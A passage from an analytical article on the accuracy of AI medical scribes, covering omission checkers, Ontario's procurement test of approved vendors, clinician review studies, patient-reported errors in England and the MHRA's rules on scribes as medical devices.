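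By this count, GPT-4 left out an average of 3.7 facts per note and Llama 2 70B left out 9.8. Both models are old, and the study also used GPT-4 to judge the notes. A total is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor way to flag individual notes because ten trivial omissions can add up to the same penalty as one missing allergy. Schumacher and colleagues also didn't measure how often a cut-off would flag an acceptable note.

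### When the fact appears elsewhere in the note

Both remedies in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* failed on notes like Draft B, which still state the missing fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes. The single-call prompt flagged four (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate on complete notes.

A note that is missing one mention of a fact but keeps another may or may not be faulty, depending on the review standard. In 55 of the 61 such notes that the researchers built, the remaining mention was under a different heading from the mention they removed, often in the assessment or plan.

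The checkers pass these notes partly because of their instructions. Under the published prompt for a simpler version of the pipeline, the checker counts a fact as present even if the note records it in an unexpected section. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this. For an allergy, the checker would have to answer "Does the allergy section record the penicillin reaction?", and draft B would fail.

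Missing-value markers might also help. Fu and colleagues' *AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness when models compared edited documents with the originals, and inserting a placeholder wherever text was missing recovered much of the lost accuracy. A checker can't insert placeholders into a clinical note because it doesn't know where the gaps are, but a template can supply some of them. If the allergy section of draft B read "[NOT MENTIONED]", the checker could compare that statement with the transcript and find it false.

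### False alarms in real scribe notes

Each test note had one planted omission, but notes from real products often lack several facts. The researchers therefore ran three of their checks on all 87 census notes with a verified omission and on 174 census notes with no identified errors. The last two columns below give estimated results for 100 typical census notes, about 15 of which would have a verified omission. These estimates assume that a check flags notes with other kinds of error as often as notes with no errors.

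| Check | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes without errors flagged | Correct flags per 100 notes | Other flags per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 29.9% | 9.8% | 5 | 8 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% | 8 | 19 |
| Single-call prompt, flag below 10 | 85.1% | 44.2% | 13 | 37 |
| Single-call prompt, flag below 8 | 32.2% | 5.2% | 5 | 4 |

The pipeline's false-alarm rate was eight times its rate on the constructed notes. A clinician using it would get about 27 warnings per 100 notes, and only eight of those would concern notes with a verified omission. With so many other warnings, clinicians might start dismissing all of them unread.

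The census used a strict review standard, so some of the other 19 warnings are probably justified, and the false-alarm rates are upper limits. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with omissions. Based on overlap in wording, 34 of them had a warning that seemed to be about the same fact verified in the census.

The last row shows the best results, but the researchers chose its cut-off using these same notes, so it would probably do worse on new ones. It caught 28 omission notes, only two more than the best of the eight designs, but raised about half as many false alarms. The right cut-off also depends on the product. With the original cut-off of 10, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a clinic would have to set its own cut-off using notes that someone had already checked.

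The work a false alarm creates depends on what the warning contains. The pipeline identifies each missing fact and quotes the transcript. It listed 60 facts across those 45 notes, so a clinician would usually have one or two specific points to check. The researchers treat the single-call prompt's output as a score alone, which would leave the clinician to compare the whole note with the transcript. The prompt also asks the model to list the omissions it found, but the researchers did not evaluate that list.

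Even a correct warning may not be worth an interruption. In the test on 47 consultations, the pipeline's only false alarm was for a note that did omit the patient's age, 74. It counted as false because the audit step had graded the age as critical and Fox disagreed. Without seeing the model's grades, Fox graded ten facts that had triggered the rule, and only one seemed critical. After reading the model's reasons, Fox accepted six as critical and considered all ten worth recording.

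Loosening the rule would produce many more false warnings. When the researchers let missing supporting facts trigger a warning on the constructed notes, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the system also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. They did not measure how long clinicians took to deal with a warning or how long the checks took to run. Run time matters because a check that finishes after sign-off can't help the clinician correct the draft.

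## Ontario's test of twenty approved AI scribes

Comparing AI scribes is a lot of work for a single clinic. Supply Ontario, the government agency that handles purchasing for the Canadian province, did some of it for clinics by drawing up a list of approved vendors. The Ministry of Health, the provincial agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which advises doctors on digital tools, all helped. Clinics can buy from the list at a discount or choose a product that isn't on it.

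The agency tested the products' notes as part of the selection. Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published the results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* in May 2026. The 20 vendors she examined had all won approval, and all had submitted notes with errors.

### Two recordings and forty notes

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The vendors ran them through their products and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was accurate and complete. Spence's office later reviewed their comments.

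| What the evaluators found | Approved vendors (of 20) | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned | Among the 9 that fabricated content | Hallucination |
| Anxiety that nobody had discussed | Among the same 9 | Hallucination |
| "No masses found", though nobody had discussed masses | Among the same 9 | Probably default-filling |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 | Hallucination or mishearing |
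| Key mental-health details missing | 17 in at least one note, 6 in both | Omission |

"No masses found" is a stock phrase for a normal examination. A later reader would assume that someone had felt for a lump, and might not repeat the examination. The invented referrals and blood tests are easier to notice, because somebody has to arrange them.

The wrong drugs could have come from speech recognition or from the drafting model. The auditor doesn't name the drugs or say what the transcripts contained, so we can't tell which. Of the 20 products, 12 recorded a wrong drug and 17 missed mental-health details, so at least nine must have done both.

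Six vendors missed mental-health details in both of their test notes and 11 missed them in one, so 23 of the 40 notes were incomplete. The auditor's chart of these results lists only the first six vendors under "incomplete information", which makes omissions look like the rarest failure when they were the most common. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting at which Spence presented the audit, repeats the chart's figure as 30%.

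OntarioMD had some warning of this from its own earlier evaluation of scribes. Its slides on that evaluation, *Sustainable Implementation of AI Scribes in Ontario* (2025), list mental-health visits and physical examinations among the challenging scenarios.

### What the two recordings can show

In the test, products from many vendors failed in these ways when working from the same audio, and most had trouble capturing the mental-health details in the recordings. The test can't show how often any of the products makes mistakes in a clinic.

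One reason is that the 40 notes cover only two conversations, so they are not 40 independent trials. If the doctor in one recording pronounced a drug's name unclearly, that alone could account for all 12 wrong drugs. Some of the products may also use the same speech-recognition software or language model, and would then tend to make the same mistakes.

Two notes are also far too few to show that a scribe does not invent content. If errors are independent, a scribe that invents something in 30% of its notes would have about an even chance (0.7² = 0.49) of producing two notes without an invention. The 11 vendors with no recorded fabrication may therefore be no better than the nine with one.

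Whether all 20 vendors had errors also depends on the review standard. Fox and colleagues found an error in nearly every note in their sample when they told the reviewing model to be lenient toward suspected errors. The Ontario evaluators wrote comments to support a score, and the auditor later sorted those comments into types. She doesn't grade the errors by severity or compare the notes with ones that doctors wrote. But a wrong drug would count as an error under any reasonable standard, so the 12 vendors with that error are stronger evidence of a problem than the total of 20.

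The vendors could also have made their products look better than they were, because they produced the notes offline and Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration. Each vendor signed a statement that its notes were unedited, but it could still have run a recording through its product several times and submitted the best result. The auditor doesn't allege that any vendor did this.

Spence recommended mandatory live demonstrations, and Supply Ontario agreed to "consider" them for future purchases. They are evidently practical. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded body, later used them to choose vendors for a national programme.

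### A 4% weight for accuracy

Supply Ontario selected vendors in two stages. Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, including the ability to generate comprehensive notes. They then needed 371 of 530 points on the criteria below to be approved.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
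| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security, including outside audits | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score. Suppose a vendor matched the average on everything else but scored zero for accuracy:

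405 − 12 + 0 = 393

It would still pass, with 22 points to spare. By contrast, a vendor with perfectly accurate notes and no presence in Ontario could reach at most

530 − 159 = 371

This equals the pass mark, so such a vendor would have needed every other available point to pass. Willingness to sign the province's contract without changes counted for more than two and a half times as much as accurate notes.

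The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. The minimum scores matter more. The average approved vendor earned 77% of the points outside accuracy, and the pass mark was 70%. If accuracy carried a share w of the total, a vendor with that average and a zero for accuracy would fail only if

0.77 × (1 − w) < 0.70

which requires a w of more than about 9%. Doubling the weight to 8% would still let the vendor through, whereas any minimum score for accuracy would stop it.

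Supply Ontario rejected the higher weights because it considers the mandatory requirements and scored criteria sufficient together. This is a weak defence on accuracy, because the first stage relied on the vendors' own declarations. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems, but it described them as a way to emphasise security and privacy and didn't commit to one for accuracy.

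### Approval on the vendors' word

Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside security audit or certification, and five submitted neither a threat risk assessment nor a privacy impact assessment. The rules let vendors provide these documents later if they gave a date, and all 20 declared that they had them. The agency also accepted the vendors' word that they kept patient data in Canada. It asked vendors to describe their controls against bias, such as poorer results for patients with certain accents, but did not ask for test results.

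Ontario's test had no pass mark for accuracy, but buyers could easily have thought it did. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the public page for the approved list, states that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". OntarioMD's *AI scribes* states that the products "have met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". A doctor reading that would probably assume that the products had passed an accuracy test.

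Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, consider this reliance on vendors' claims more important than the hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they call for independent verification by the agency or an outside body. They also cite Vescera's (2026) investigation of one approved vendor, *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, which found that the company's site carried testimonials from doctors who may not exist.

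### Were the tested versions out of date?

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government procurement, objected that the errors had arisen only in testing. He said the tested software was "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to a Canadian Press story carried by the Saskatchewan radio station CJME. He also said that doctors who used scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. Spence replied that scribes were in use and that her own doctor had recently used one.

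Crawford is right that these 40 notes harmed no patient, and a test is meant to find errors. His point would be more reassuring if vendors had been required to correct the errors and retake the test, but the auditor describes no such requirement, and all 20 products went on the list.

Other critics objected that the results were old. Will Falk, a health-care consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), said that it was "not news" that "2024-era scribes hallucinated". Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe in Alberta, also dated the tests to 2024. He told Glauser (2026), in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, that models have become much more accurate since then.

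The auditor gives no date for the tests, but other documents narrow it down:

- **Late 2024:** The selection process probably began. Heidi Health, an Australian vendor that initially missed out, wrote in a 2025 open letter that the process had started six months earlier.
- **22 January 2025:** The process was still under way. OntarioMD told clinics that it expected a list by March.
- **27 April 2025:** The approved list took effect, according to Supply Ontario.
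- **3 June 2025:** The agency announced the list in Supply Ontario's *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025).

The tests therefore took place between about late 2024 and April 2025. Li's date is plausible, but these documents don't rule out the first months of 2025. The C.D. Howe Institute describes the findings as applying to tools in use through summer 2025, which is too late for tests that came before approval. When the audit appeared, the tested versions were between one year and about a year and a half old.

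The products may have improved a great deal since they were tested, so the results are a poor guide to what the same vendors sell now. But the three commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues tested in mid-2026 made similar errors, including recording wrong drugs, inventing examination findings and leaving out important facts.

The age of the tests is also a problem for the approvals based on them, which run until April 2028. The agency reopened the list in January 2026, but only to vendors it had not already approved (Supply Ontario, 2026). The list has since grown to 29 vendors, including Heidi, but that round did not retest the original 20. If models change as quickly as the critics say, the province needs to repeat the test regularly, using recordings that vendors haven't seen.

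### Confirming that a doctor has read the note

The other main reply to the audit was that doctors check the notes. Crawford stressed in CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* that doctors make the final decisions on matters such as prescribing. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Glauser that doctors are responsible for correcting a scribe's note, just as they are for correcting a medical student's.

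Ontario left it to doctors to check the notes. OntarioMD issued guidelines on reviewing them, and the products had to let clinicians edit them. But the province did not require a sign-off feature for clinicians to confirm that they had checked each note. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario make vendors add one.

Supply Ontario, which answered this recommendation instead of the ministry, said it agreed but promised only to work with vendors to determine "the feasibility" of mandatory confirmation in future purchases. That promise doesn't cover the products doctors already use. Spence's office will check on progress after two years and again after five.

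A confirmation step would at least record who accepted each note, but it can't show that the person read it carefully. A busy doctor could soon be clicking it out of habit. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, a commentary from a Canadian think tank, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue that clinical review doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The step would also help more with some of the errors in Ontario's test than with others. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug has a good chance of noticing the wrong name in the plan, but is less likely to notice that a remark about the patient's mental health is missing, because the page gives no sign of it. One of the Supply Ontario criteria calls for a warning when the software fails to process or transcribe part of a conversation, but this wouldn't help if the remark was transcribed and the drafting model then left it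 out. To catch that omission, the confirmation screen would have to show what the patient said about the subject next to what the note contains.

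## Errors in live use and the clinician's review

Officials in Ontario answered the audit by pointing out that doctors check the notes. How much protection this gives depends on how many errors doctors catch. If a draft contains E errors and the clinician corrects a share c of them before sign-off, then

errors left in the record = E × (1 − c)

Most of the studies described so far estimate E. Much less is known about c. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 52 studies of scribes in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Only four were randomised trials, few formally checked accuracy, and hardly any tracked errors or harm in routine care.

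### Two scribes against usual documentation

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, ran a two-month randomised trial at UCLA Health from November 2024 to January 2025. They assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to its competitor Nabla or to their usual way of writing notes. According to the preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the researchers recruited participants through department-wide emails and referrals from managers. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%, about 15,000 visits in total.

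The table shows the changes relative to the usual-documentation group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
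| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Only Nabla clearly saved time, and the saving was small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The comparison group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so the difference is about 23 seconds. The burnout results look better, but they come from questionnaires, and the physicians knew whether they had a scribe. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm them.

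The time figures also don't measure how well physicians review the drafts, since a physician who glances at a draft and signs it saves more time than one who reads every line.

Physicians in the trial rated how often they came across clinically significant errors on a five-point scale. The average was 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". The most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health. The researchers recorded one adverse event, which was mild.

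### Errors that users can't report

Physicians can report only the errors they notice. Suppose two physicians each receive 100 drafts containing 30 errors in total.

| | Errors in the drafts | Noticed and corrected | Left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful physician | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Hurried physician | 30 | 9 | 21 |

In a survey, the careful physician would report three times as many errors as the hurried one, even though their drafts were equally accurate. The hurried physician would probably also be happier with the product. A low number of reported errors can therefore mean that a scribe is accurate or that its users aren't checking the drafts.

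British general practitioners (GPs) gave a somewhat less favourable account in *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey with 1,003 respondents. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 32% reported errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Even so, 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. The GPs most often linked errors to consultations with several people present, complex histories and visits not held in English. Doctors would also find these visits hardest to remember in detail, so the GPs may have missed more errors in them.

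Some errors are easy for a cardiologist to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch-language drafts in which pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, became "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol became a remark that the patient was having no fun. The same clinic caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft for a patient who had talked about their cancer history. This error is more dangerous because it is fluent and medically plausible, so a colleague reading it later would have no reason to doubt it.

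Clinicians also can't recognise some errors from memory. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes processed simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors and carried 11 and 12 of them into the notes. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language hears only the interpreter's version of the patient's words, so a note that repeats the error would match what the clinician remembers.

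### What physicians found in their own drafts

Asking physicians to assess specific drafts gives better figures than asking for a general impression. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports accidental omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts that physicians assessed during a pilot at UC Davis Health in California in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians, all volunteers, produced 7,545 notes with the scribe. The researchers asked each of them to assess ten drafts on each of two days, but most assessed fewer.

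The physicians usually assessed a draft on the day of the visit and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form. To report omissions, they answered whether the draft lacked anything they would have included without the AI. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
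| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About one in five hallucinations was serious by this measure, compared with one in nine omissions. Hallucinations were also more likely than omissions to be major in the Tortus experiments, but major omissions far outnumbered major hallucinations there. The numbers are about equal in this pilot, though with only 16 serious cases, that difference may be chance.

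The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication. Another omitted a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of the drafts were free of significant errors. They counted only ratings of 4 and 5 as significant, so a false statement that a patient was on methadone, which got a 3, didn't count. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

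The pilot also provides rare data on how much physicians edit, which the vendor supplied for 960 notes. In the median note, physicians changed 9.0% of the words, and in 143 notes (14.9%) they changed nothing. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The researchers don't report how many of the unedited drafts contained errors. If serious errors were as common in those drafts as in the assessed ones, the share of all notes that went into the record with a serious error and no edits would be

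0.149 × 0.053 = 0.008

or about 60 of the 7,545. The true number may be lower, because accurate drafts need less editing. On the other hand, a physician can rewrite half a note for style and still leave a wrong dose in it, so unedited notes aren't the only ones that matter.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time as a sign of how vigilant physicians are. This share is easy to track, but a rise could mean either that the drafts have improved or that physicians have stopped reading them. A clinic would have to check some of the unedited notes to find out which.

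*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, also relied on clinicians auditing their own notes. It argues that independent validation is difficult because vendors keep their algorithms private. That is a weak reason, since Fox and colleagues audited commercial scribes without access to their algorithms. The bigger obstacle is probably obtaining recordings of real visits and permission to use them.

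A second reviewer with the recording would allow a rough estimate of what physicians miss. If the physician finds a errors, the reviewer finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

E ≈ (a × b) / m

With 12 errors found by the physician, 20 by the reviewer and 8 by both, the estimated total is 30 (12 × 20 / 8), so the physician missed about 18. The formula assumes that the two search independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If both tend to overlook the same omissions, the estimate will be too low.

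### Editing in three minutes

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied what remains in a draft after hurried doctors edit it. The drafts were summaries of hospital stays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote from patients' records, not from speech or transcripts.

The researchers took 100 admissions to NYU Langone hospitals in New York. Each had one summary by the patient's own doctors and one by the software. Ten doctors in training had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing which was which. Two of eight senior doctors then compared each pair of edited summaries, also without knowing the source.

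The editors changed 31.5% of the AI summaries and 44.8% of the doctors' summaries. The senior doctors rated the edited AI summaries as more complete. But when they judged which version had less invented or erroneous content, they preferred the doctors' summary in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI summary in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

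More errors remained in the AI summaries after editing, which Small and colleagues call the first evidence that AI drafts "may influence time-constrained clinicians to make more documentation errors". But nobody counted the errors before editing, so the results don't show that the drafts made the editors less careful. Suppose the AI summaries started with ten errors and the editors removed six, while the doctors' summaries started with four and the editors removed two. The AI summaries would end up with twice as many errors, although the editors had caught a larger share of them.

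The setting also differs from a clinic visit because the editors had never met these patients, whereas a doctor using a scribe was in the room. But the editors could check against the full record, while the doctor may have only memory, especially if the product deletes the recording.

### Measuring detection and making errors visible

To measure c directly, researchers could plant known errors in drafts and count how many of them clinicians correct. The clinicians would hold simulated visits with trained actors, then review drafts containing errors such as a missing allergy, an unsupported "no known allergies" or a wrong dose. As in Berdahl and colleagues' study, the clinicians shouldn't know the purpose, because if they did, they would look harder than usual. To tell reliably whether a review aid raises detection from 50% to 70%, an experiment would need about 90 planted errors with the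 aid and 90 without it, and more if each clinician reviewed several errors.

Such an experiment could compare different aids. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with Epic, which makes the summary tool, to add citations linking facts in the draft to the clinical notes they came from. A scribe can likewise link each sentence to a passage in the transcript. The table lists what this aid and two others could be expected to do for an allergy entry.

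| Error in the draft | Link from each sentence to the transcript | List of facts missing from the note | Required confirmation of allergies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aspirin allergy that nobody mentioned | Finds no supporting passage | No help | Prompts a check |
| The patient's penicillin rash left out | No sentence to click on | Quotes the patient's words | Prompts a check |
| "No known allergies" when nobody asked | Finds no supporting passage | No help | Prompts a check |
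| A drug name misheard by the software | Leads to the same wrong word, unless it plays the audio | Repeats the wrong word | Depends on memory |

Links from the note to the transcript help catch mainly invented content, and only if the clinician clicks on them. A long note may have 30 sentences, and checking each would use up much of the time the scribe saved. The software would help more by highlighting the sentences for which it found no source.

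Required confirmation works for more kinds of error, but it depends on what clinicians have to confirm. A question about one field ("Did you ask about allergies today?") is harder to answer without thinking than a request to confirm the whole note, which Ontario's auditor recommended. The software should probably show such questions only for allergies, new drugs and doses, so that clinicians don't start clicking through them.

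### Patients who found the errors

Patients who read their letters and records see some of the errors that their doctors missed, which surveys of doctors don't count. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after patients told its local branches about mistakes in their records. It published its findings in July 2026 in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*

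The research combined a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 with 44 accounts from people who chose to send in their experiences. Several accounts describe errors that the patient noticed and the professional hadn't. One patient, who also works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The service eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, read notes in the NHS app that didn't match what they had meant to say. The accounts also included praise, such as from a patient whose clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

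Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, passes on more cases from Healthwatch that the *Guardian* had reported:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was left with the opposite result.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
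- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac. The doctor had neither prescribed it nor discussed it.

These cases show that serious errors can survive review, but 44 volunteered accounts can't establish how often. Most patients wouldn't know to check for such errors either. Of the 2,795 poll respondents who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments may not have involved one. Healthwatch points out that it is unclear whether records made with scribes are more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

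Patients seem to think this check matters. In the poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with a scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its output. Healthwatch wants regulators to set consistent national standards that cover what clinicians must check and how.

### Which scribes count as medical devices in England

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Two weeks after Healthwatch published its findings, the MHRA explained in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that whether a scribe falls under its rules depends on the purpose the manufacturer intends.

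| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a visit for a clinician to review | No |
| Puts facts from the visit into structured fields for a clinician to confirm | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary for a clinician to edit | No |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers suggested diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
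| Saves notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

Stanciuc's article suggests that no scribe in use is regulated as a medical device. But the MHRA's classification depends on a product's functions and the claims made for it, so an update or a new advertisement can turn a scribe into a device. The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar technologies could face different rules because of their marketing. It is also concerned that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts.

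All the products in the first three rows depend on a clinician's review, and because they aren't medical devices, their makers can sell them without meeting device rules. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England and the regulator, leaves the review to users and asks hospital boards to train staff, monitor risks and consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It doesn't set a minimum rate at which reviewers must detect errors or require anyone to measure that rate. The national registry relies on suppliers to certify themselves, much as Ontario relied on vendors' declarations.

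In its guidance, the MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk and tells manufacturers to try design changes first. By that standard, a banner with a reminder to check the note is a poor substitute for a missing-value marker. The MHRA also states that a product can remind clinicians about potentially missing data without becoming a medical device, so the rules don't discourage vendors from adding a prompt about allergies.

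The rules may change, because the MHRA is revising its medical device regulations and a national commission on AI in healthcare has made 44 recommendations. The government replied in October in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44.

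### A standard sentence about consent

A default entry can also be about the recording itself. A 2025 legal complaint against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleges that notes falsely stated that patients had consented to being recorded. The complaint is one side's account, so it doesn't establish what happened in any visit or how the statement got into the notes.

The allegation matters because a signed note may be used as evidence that the patient agreed to be recorded. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. If a patient later objects, a false statement of consent in the note would contradict the patient in the clinician's name. If software adds the same statement to every note, it is poor evidence even for patients who did agree, because it would appear whether or not they had.

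English rules differ, but a default consent sentence would cause a similar problem. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires clinicians to tell patients about the scribe at the start of a session and let them object, but doesn't require explicit consent. In the survey of British GPs, 63% of scribe users routinely asked for consent. An automatic statement that the "patient consented to recording" would be unreliable in the notes of the other 37%.

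Clinicians should ask for the patient's consent before they start recording, so the transcript given to a drafting model usually won't show whether the patient agreed. The clinician should therefore enter the patient's answer separately, in a field that starts blank, and the software could keep the microphone off until that is done.
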